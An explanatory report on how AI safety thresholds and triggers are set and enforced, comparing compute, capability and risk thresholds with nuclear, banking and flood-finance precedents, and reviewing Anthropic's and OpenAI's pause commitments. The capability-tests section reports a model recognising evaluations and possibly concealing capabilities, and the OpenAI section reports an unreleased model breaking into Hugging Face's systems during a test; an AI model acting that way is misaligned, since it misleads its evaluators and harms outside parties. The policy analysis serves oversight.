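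The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report AI incidents only after harm has occurred, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Under the California law, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if death, injury or property damage follows. This is partly because incident reports are meant to describe something that has already happened. But the developer may see the theft and never see the harm, which happens outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Their precedent is WHO's rule that a government must report even one case of smallpox.

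### How early a trigger has to be

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose that it doubles every *d* months, that the response takes *T* months to put in place, and that someone checks the level every *t* months. In the worst case, the level is just under the trigger at one check, so nobody acts. The trigger fires at the next check, *t* months later, and the response is ready *T* months after that. By then the danger has been growing for *T* + *t* months, which is (*T* + *t*)/*d* doublings. To be ready in time, planners must put the trigger no higher than:

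trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^((*T* + *t*)/*d*)

If the danger level is 100, the hazard doubles every 4 months, a response takes 12 months and checks are 4 months apart, the hazard can grow for 16 months before the response is complete. That is four doublings, a 16-fold increase, so the trigger should be 100 ÷ 16, or 6.25. A hazard just under 6.25 at one check reaches about 12.5 by the next, when the trigger fires, and about 100 a year later, when the response is complete.

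| What changes | Doubling time | Response time | Time between checks | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 months | 12 months | 4 months | 6.25 |
| Monthly checks | 4 | 12 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Response twice as fast | 4 | 6 | 4 | 17.7 |
| Danger grows half as fast | 8 | 12 | 4 | 25 |
| Growth stops when the trigger fires | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50 |

Four months is a realistic doubling time for some measures of AI. In 2023, Amodei estimated that available computation grows eightfold a year, which means it doubles every four months. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024. Neither computation nor task length is a measure of danger, and METR's estimates depend on the choice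 of tasks. Its previous set of tasks gave 165 days for the period since 2023.

An error in the estimated doubling time can lead planners to set the trigger too high. In November 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. A planner who had trusted the first estimate would have set the trigger at 25. With a true doubling time of 4.7 months, the danger would pass 100 more than six months before the response was ready, and would be at about 265 when the response was ready.

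As the last row of the table shows, a developer that stops training when the trigger fires also stops its own model's growth, so the buffer does not have to cover the response time. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on this. Its sixfold buffer covered a fourfold interval between tests and left a factor of 1.5, or a little over two months at Amodei's rate. That could be enough for a company that had paused, but it is far too little for one that keeps scaling during the year it spends building safeguards. After dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic needed either a much earlier trigger or safeguards prepared well in advance.

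A pause by one company also doesn't stop other developers from improving their models. In its mid-2026 tests, AISI found that the most cyber-capable model with published weights was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. That is less than the 12 months assumed here for the response, so by the time the company finished its safeguards, anyone might be able to download a model with similar skills.

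Google DeepMind's framework applies a version of this reasoning in its "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. The thresholds account for *t* but not *T*. DeepMind also says it may test more often if progress outpaces its "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the company never defines this buffer, and scores the company 10 percent on how it decides when to test. The paper recommends a fixed, frequent schedule because a jump in capability may be too large to prepare for by the time someone notices it.

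Early triggers have a practical advantage: testers can still measure whether a model has reached them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the danger began at tasks of 100 hours, METR could not tell when a model reached that level, but it could tell when one reached 6.25 hours.

### The price of false alarms

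An early trigger will often fire for nothing. The danger might stop growing at 50, in which case a response that began at 12.5 was never needed. The usual rule for deciding whether to act anyway is:

act if probability × loss > cost

Under this rule, the lowest probability worth acting on is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If holding back an AI model cost $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, a developer should hold the model back whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent. At probabilities close to that, about 99 of every 100 delays would turn out to have been unnecessary, but each would still have been the right decision. If the loss were $4 billion, the developer should hold the model back only when the chance is above 50 percent. Rare, enormous harms therefore justify early triggers, even if most turn out to be false alarms.

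By the same rule, GAO's four false alarms for every failing bank would have been acceptable if a failure cost more than five times as much as intervening. Anthropic's decision to strengthen its protections in May 2025 may also have been sound, even without proof of danger.

The cost in this rule must include any harm the action does, which in a nuclear evacuation may include deaths among the old and sick. The person deciding may also not bear the loss. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that if a terrorist used an AI system to develop a biological weapon, the harm would fall on society, not on the developer. If the company in the example would bear only $10 billion of the $200 billion loss, it would be in its own interest to wait until the chance of that loss reached 20 percent.

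Repeated false alarms also raise the probability needed to justify acting, because people eventually stop cooperating and the same spending then prevents less harm. If cooperation halves while the cost stays the same, that probability doubles, and the trigger has to move later. Enough false alarms can therefore make a correctly set trigger too early.

One remedy is to split the response into a small step taken while the probability of harm is low and a larger one taken later. A nuclear Alert puts staff on standby long before anyone evacuates the public. For a government-led AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would lead to a pause. An unnecessary report does little harm, and officials can treat many of them as routine.

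### Forecasts that release money

Many triggers, including barrier rules, stress tests, virus scores and dual-use reviews, start from something known and look ahead to harm that has not happened. AI testers also start from an observation, a test score, but more steps have to follow before anyone is hurt. At a reactor that has lost two barriers, only the third has to fail. With an AI model, the skill it showed in testing has to carry over to real work, a malicious person has to get access to the model, and that person has to succeed.

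Humanitarian agencies have gone further than most regulators by paying out on forecasts alone. In forecast-based financing, as the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre describes it, an aid agency agrees in advance with weather services and communities which actions are worth taking once a forecast reaches a set probability, and budgets for each action. The agency accepts that it will sometimes have "acted in vain". The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society began developing such triggers for monsoon floods in 2015, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid.

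In 2020 the UN tried the method on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, sets out its two stages:

- Readiness: a European forecasting model gives a better than 50 percent chance, ten days ahead, that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station will stay above 100,000 cubic meters per second for three days. A flood of that size comes about once in five years.
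- Activation: the Bangladeshi government's five-day forecast puts the water 0.85 meters above the official danger level.

Fifty-five years of records put the one-in-ten-year flood at about 1 meter above the danger level, and a survey of houses showed that this is roughly where water covers the floor and families have to leave. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimeters, so the designers lowered the trigger by 15 centimeters, to 0.85 meters. This is a buffer like those in the AI frameworks, here based on a measured error. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and declared when a trigger had been met. The UN had approved the money beforehand, so nobody had to debate it during the emergency.

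The readiness trigger was met on July 4, and aid workers began phoning households to confirm their details. Activation followed on July 11. The flood was forecast to peak on July 17. From July 14, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to 23,434 households by mobile phone. After the previous year's flood, equivalent payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

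Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared these households with others on the same lists that were not paid because they had no working account with the one payment company WFP used. Three months later, 84 percent of children in the paid households had eaten three meals the day before, against 80 percent in the others, and life satisfaction was 19 percent higher. The paid households had also done more to prepare, such as moving livestock, and lost about 10 percent fewer animals. The study was not a randomized trial, and the paid households were slightly better educated and may have differed in ways the surveys missed.

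*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials that tested timing more directly, in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. They compared villages that received cash around the flood peak with villages that received the same amount a month or more later. In the first weeks, the early group ate somewhat better, with a food score 2.4 percent higher, and relied less on measures such as skipping meals. Once the late group received its cash, the two groups were about equal.

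The Nepal trial also shows that a response can take longer than the lead time. The trigger fired on October 8, 2022, and the river peaked the next day. The first payments went out on October 11, much sooner than ordinary aid but two days after the peak.

These trials did not measure the harm from false alarms, because in both countries the forecast flood came and WFP had chosen the recipients in both groups beforehand. WFP acknowledges that acting early can mean choosing recipients less accurately. The best evidence on errors is Hassan's check of the 2020 triggers against river records since 1987. The readiness level was reached five times, and the river went on to the activation level in only two of those years. In three other years the river reached the activation level with no readiness alert. These errors matter less than they would for an evacuation order, because a false readiness alert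 leads mostly to unnecessary phone calls and the UN's plan could release money on the activation trigger alone.

The scheme has since grown. The 2024 activation reached 478,140 people, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). Readiness now requires a forecast of a one-in-ten-year flow, which should make alerts rarer. For flash floods, which give much less warning, the agencies have partly returned to acting on observed hazards. When WFP and its partners confirmed a trigger at Moulavibazar in April 2026, the river was already over the danger level and crops were under water.

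### What remains unusual about AI

AI commitments are therefore not unique in looking ahead. AI Frontiers names four features of AI risk (rapid change, adversaries, breadth and harm to outsiders) and, for each, identifies a field that has dealt with it, such as finance for fast-moving risks and cybersecurity for adversaries. Three other features are harder to match with another field.

AI capability has no known ceiling, whereas a reactor holds a fixed amount of fuel and engineers can estimate a river's range of floods from its history. AI capability keeps exceeding what the tests can measure, as METR's 16-hour limit shows. Computer performance was just as open-ended, and export officials responded by raising their limit nearly a thousandfold as powerful machines became common. A developer can't raise a threshold for help with biological weapons in the same way, because the help is no less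 dangerous once it is common.

For the worst cases, there are also no past catastrophes to calibrate on. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the companies' thresholds. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but had to assume much of the rest. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. Even with 55 years of river levels, the designers in Bangladesh got more false readiness alerts than true ones.

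Finally, the company that makes the model also tests it and, unlike the flood forecasters, has a commercial interest in a result below the threshold. Self-measurement is common in other fields, but regulators can check what a bank or a nuclear plant reports. Anterola and colleagues note that AI companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

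## Triggers on inputs, on tested capabilities and on estimated risk

Regulators in older fields have set triggers on inputs, on tested properties and on estimated risk, and AI policy draws on all three. For an AI model, some of these are much easier for outsiders to check than others. A government can estimate training computation from the number of chips and how long they ran. The developer's tests of what the model can do mostly stay inside the company, and nobody has all the facts needed to estimate how likely the model is to lead to a catastrophe.

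### What other regulators measure

Rules that count inputs are the simplest to apply. US export limits on computers and chips work this way, and so do the rules for chemical sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires a site to plan for a worst-case release if any one process holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of ammonia. Inspectors can check this from the size of the tanks without judging how well the site is run. A well-run plant with 3,000 pounds of chlorine therefore has duties that a badly run one with 2,000 pounds does not have.

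Drug trials base their triggers on test results. In a common design for the first trial of a cancer drug, doctors give three patients a low dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more get the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have had severe side effects, the doctors stop raising it. They set the condition, the count and the response before treating anyone, much as NIH did with its tenfold growth limit for EcoHealth's viruses. But a drug trial measures the harm itself on a small scale, which AI testers can't do with a biological weapon.

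Aviation and nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds, which are limits on the estimated likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised that the probability of failures preventing a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. No manufacturer could confirm so low a probability by flying the aircraft, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

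Under the NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. Those increases are far too small to observe, so the NRC's staff use a substitute limit that engineers can calculate, about one instance of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The United States has had roughly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation and one core meltdown at a large plant. That record is consistent with the goal, but also with a rate several times worse.

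### The compute thresholds in law

Legislators writing rules for AI have mostly chosen an input, training compute.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
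| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. With revenue over $500 million: also publish and follow a frontier safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement |

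In Europe, the threshold creates a presumption that a model has the most advanced capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Notice can therefore be due before training ends. A provider may contest the presumption but has the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities equivalent.

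California and New York count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, as well as the original training run, toward a model's total compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Neither law requires a developer to hold back a model because of the compute that went into it, but New York requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they operate one.

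The main effect of the state thresholds is that large developers must write thresholds of their own. Their frameworks must describe how they define and assess the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model has them. The input trigger therefore determines which companies must have capability triggers, but the states let each company decide which capabilities count and where to set the triggers.

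### Compute as a first filter

Few people defend training compute as a measure of danger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but still want regulators to use it, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. They would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look and some early precautions, such as better security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes the same position in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

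*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because it is easy to quantify and hard to hide, governments can deny it to particular buyers, and only a few companies make the chips. For similar reasons, California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training, all of which are criteria that capability tests meet poorly.

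One objection to compute thresholds is that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today, a developer could reach it with 10^25 in about two years at the slow end and in less than seven months at the fast end. The model would then be below California's threshold and on the edge of Europe's.

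The leading companies also use more compute every year, so their newest models stay above the threshold. The models that fall below it have abilities that were new a year or two earlier. That may not matter if the purpose is to watch the frontier, as it is in California, where the yearly review is meant to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A threshold with that purpose should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone make a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. California's legislators noted that smaller or older models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might need another law.

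Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from this later work, and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. California and New York count the extra training but not the compute a model uses when it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are a useful pre-screen but don't account for what happens once the model is in use.

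Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer is another gap. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

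Models below the thresholds have already caught up with models that were probably above them. A common rule of thumb for the compute in a training run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × words (tokens) of training text

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The estimate leaves out failed runs and experiments. In January 2025 the company released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

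The computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against a regime that relies only on a compute threshold. It is weaker against one that uses the threshold as a filter, which works as long as it catches most of the dangerous models and the resulting duties are light enough for developers of harmless models to bear. By that reasoning, a lower threshold should bring lighter duties, because it catches more models. Yet Europe has the lower threshold and the heavier duties, while California's law mainly requires disclosure and has a threshold ten times higher.

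### What capability tests miss

A capability evaluation tests the finished model, however little compute the developer used. It can identify a small model with a dangerous skill and clear a large one that lacks it, and testers can repeat it after each round of extra training. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, since they are more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

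The most basic weakness is that a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule of one success in ten tries, a model that succeeds one time in 20 would pass a task only 40 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Someone who could afford 100 tries would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The testers could also run 100 tries, but at Anthropic's limit of about $1,000 a try, ten tries at each of five tasks would cost up to $50,000, and 100 tries at each would cost up to $500,000, for one round of tests on one kind of risk. Testers can't afford to check every method, so they could miss the one that a criminal needs.

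Testers also can't try tools that nobody has built yet. Repeating the tests later helps only while the developer still controls the model, because a developer that has published the weights can't take them back.

The newest weakness is that models may recognize a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of the runs in a pre-release test by AISI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, but Anthropic's own audit found that the suspicion affected a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports the audit figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behavior changed or by how much.

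That audit examined the model's behavior, not its capabilities. A capability test would mislead only if a model that suspected it was being tested also held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that test awareness may be more common than it thinks. These doubts mostly affect low scores, which are less informative than they were in 2023. High scores are still informative because a model can't fake a skill it lacks.

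### Starting from acceptable risk

Even a perfect capability test leaves open how much capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should answer that by first deciding how much risk is acceptable. They propose three steps:

1. Set a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a certain number of people.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm.
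3. Use the risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

The capability found in the last step becomes the company's capability threshold. They think companies had mostly considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so.

A simplified risk model shows how much this can change. Suppose that:

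yearly risk = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success

Suppose also that a government sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack with the model's help. Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that gives a determined novice something like a 10 percent chance of success. With no safeguards below the tripwire, the risk stays within the limit only if such a novice tries no more than about once in 1,000 years. If one tries every ten years, the risk just below the tripwire is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100 per year, which is a hundred times too high. The developer would then need to add safeguards that stop 99 of every 100 attempts, or lower the tripwire to a 0.1 percent chance of success.

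Koessler and colleagues see several other advantages in risk thresholds. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring risks in one unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company compare biological and cyber risks, which it might otherwise hold to very different standards. A risk threshold also helps when a company rewrites its capability thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2026 for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Without a stated limit on risk, it is hard to tell whether a new capability threshold is as protective as the old one.

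SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, has been much more critical of them. In October 2023 its founder, Siméon Campos, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies fail to state an acceptable level of risk before choosing what to measure, a basic step of risk management in other industries. Anthropic's first policy, for example, gave no number for how much extra misuse risk would put a model in ASL-3. SaferAI later proposed that companies turn a stated risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, one set for signs of danger in the model and one for how well the safeguards work.

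The usual reply is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. Koessler and colleagues accept this and call it the main argument against their own proposal. One reason is the lack of past catastrophes to learn from. Another is that the people who know what the models can do work at companies, while governments hold the information about terrorists. An aircraft engineer can multiply the failure rates of parts because the rates are known and the parts mostly fail independently. Neither is true of the steps of an attack, and small disagreements about each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and one expert gives each a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 percent chance. An expert who gives each step 30 percent gets 0.24 percent, which is about 13 times lower.

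A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the estimate to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the total, and having regulators check the work. Someone must also choose the limit, and governments differ widely even on familiar dangers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly likelihood of 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels put the figure at 1 in 100 billion.

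They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI models without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. This is a better reply to the demand for a risk trigger than to SaferAI, because a company can state how much risk it would accept even if it can't yet measure whether a model exceeds it. The nuclear industry has long worked with rough estimates in a similar way, as NEI did when it ranked the loss of AC power.

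### One model, three triggers

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. If reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24, the total is 9 × 10^24. That is just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American ones, so the company training the model owes none of the duties in the table unless the Commission designates the model.

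The company tests it anyway. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards if novices using the model can complete at least half of ten harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for work on a weapon. The novices complete four in the standard test. The testers then connect the model to a search tool and let it reason for longer, and the novices complete six. Whether the capability trigger fires depends on how hard the testers try, since the standard test alone would have left the model below the threshold.

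The company next asks experts to estimate the yearly risk, which it limits to 1 in 10,000. They expect one attempted attack with the model every ten years. They think the existing safeguards would let through 1 percent of attempts, and that an attacker who got through would have a 5 percent chance of success. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 per year, which is half the limit. On this estimate, the company could release the model through its own service without the stronger safeguards that its capability threshold requires.

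| What changes | Yearly risk | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Release through the company's own service | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| One attempt a year, not one in ten years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| Published weights, with the safeguards removed | 1 in 200 | 50 times |

All three rows have the same training compute and test scores. The answer depends on how the company releases the model and on a guess about how many people would misuse it.

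Now suppose the company releases the model through its service and later gives it another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to make it better at writing advertisements. The total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify the European Commission, although the model's laboratory skills haven't changed.

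## Who decides that a threshold is met, and whether the response follows

The person who has to declare that a threshold has been met often has a reason to wait. How long they wait depends partly on what they would lose by acting and on what happens if they do nothing.

| Who decides | What must follow | If they do nothing | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shift manager | Emergency staff mobilize and officials get notice | The plant runs on with no emergency response | The NRC, through inspections and penalties |
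| Bank supervisor | At the lowest capital level, closure, generally within 90 days | The bank stays open | Inspectors general, who must review costly failures afterward |
| WHO's director-general | Non-binding advice to governments | Governments get no formal alert | Nobody, though outside panels review the episode later |
| Export licensing office | A refused sale can't go ahead | The sale waits | Other departments and the president |
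| Research institution, then the funding agency | No federal money for banned work | The project waits | The agency, which can bar an institution from funding |
| AI company | Whatever the company has promised | Training and release continue | The company's board and, since 2026, some regulators |

An exporter who needs a license can't make the sale until an official approves it, so delay hurts the exporter rather than the official. By contrast, a bank stays open and an AI company keeps training until someone decides to intervene. Bank supervisors have often put off that decision, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

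A nuclear shift manager has to declare an emergency when a threshold is met, without asking for permission, but the declaration doesn't shut the plant down, so it costs the owner relatively little. An AI company that declares a threshold met may have to hold back its most valuable product. The company also ran most of the tests, wrote the threshold and can rewrite it.

### Why a promise gets harder to keep

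In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government may fail to carry out its own best plan. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build levees there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice, so it builds the levees. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

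The same thing can happen to an AI company. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that a model will cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and that the promised pause would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of the promise is $200 million. If promising earns $300 million worth of trust from customers, employees and legislators, the promise is worth making. If the model then crosses the threshold, the company already has most of that trust and faces the full $2 billion. It will keep the promise only if:

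loss from breaking the promise > cost of keeping it

A company can promise a pause sincerely and still waive it, and the expectation of a waiver causes a second problem. Karnofsky hoped the threat of a pause would make companies prepare early, but staff who expect the company to waive the pause have much less reason to hurry, just as people who expect levees have little reason to avoid building on a flood plain.

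Kydland and Prescott recommended rules over discretion and wanted the rules to be slow to change. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that took effect only after two years. Mechanical triggers also limit discretion. Congress tied bank closures to a capital ratio so that supervisors could not reconsider at the last moment, and the World Bank had an outside firm calculate whether its pandemic bonds should pay out.

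A mechanical trigger can still fire late if it uses the wrong measure, such as the capital ratio. It also binds only people who can't change it. An AI company could state its threshold as a single number and still revise the number the week before a model reached it.

### Anthropic's safeguards and its pause

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. By then its threshold for misuse was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

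The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons. They also included more than 100 security measures, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Critics pointed out that the company was meeting a standard it had just relaxed.

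Even so, Anthropic acted on weak evidence and accepted real downsides. But its safeguards were ready, so it didn't have to pause, and that more demanding part of its promise went untested.

Anthropic removed that half in February 2026. It said that its tests had become too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had not followed with the regulation it had hoped for. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards planned for higher levels, such as security against the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

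The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. It promises to delay development only if it believes that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Critics answer that the 2023 policy made the pause unconditional, except in extreme emergencies. They argue that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. Some also recall employees telling them that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but they did not take this to mean that it might drop the pause.

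Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company gains little time if rivals are only a few months behind. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The revision makes it harder for any company to use a pause as a deadline for its own staff, who now know that the company can drop it.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and kept two of its four risk levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

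- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

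A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and a board committee can review decisions and ask for reports. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the revision clearer than the original but objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also noted that the response to Critical models was still missing.

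On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, but the word in the framework was "halt".

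A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded to both events together, so it is hard to tell what the threshold alone achieved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

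OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "until". The halt was to last only until the company had specified its safeguards, and it spent August specifying them while work that did not meet them stayed paused. On a stricter reading, development never halted, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The company also released the model before publishing the update it had expected to finish before any model became Critical. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

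The strict reading fits the 2025 text better. Still, OpenAI gave up several weeks of its most advanced work, at least partly because of its own threshold. Anthropic, which no longer had such a promise, said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

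### How firm the rating was

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several automated tests and a trial in which OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and watched without helping. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. In another trial, it broke a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

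Irregular, an outside security company, got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest category, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the top tier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, so OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra had not met it, but it chose the higher rating.

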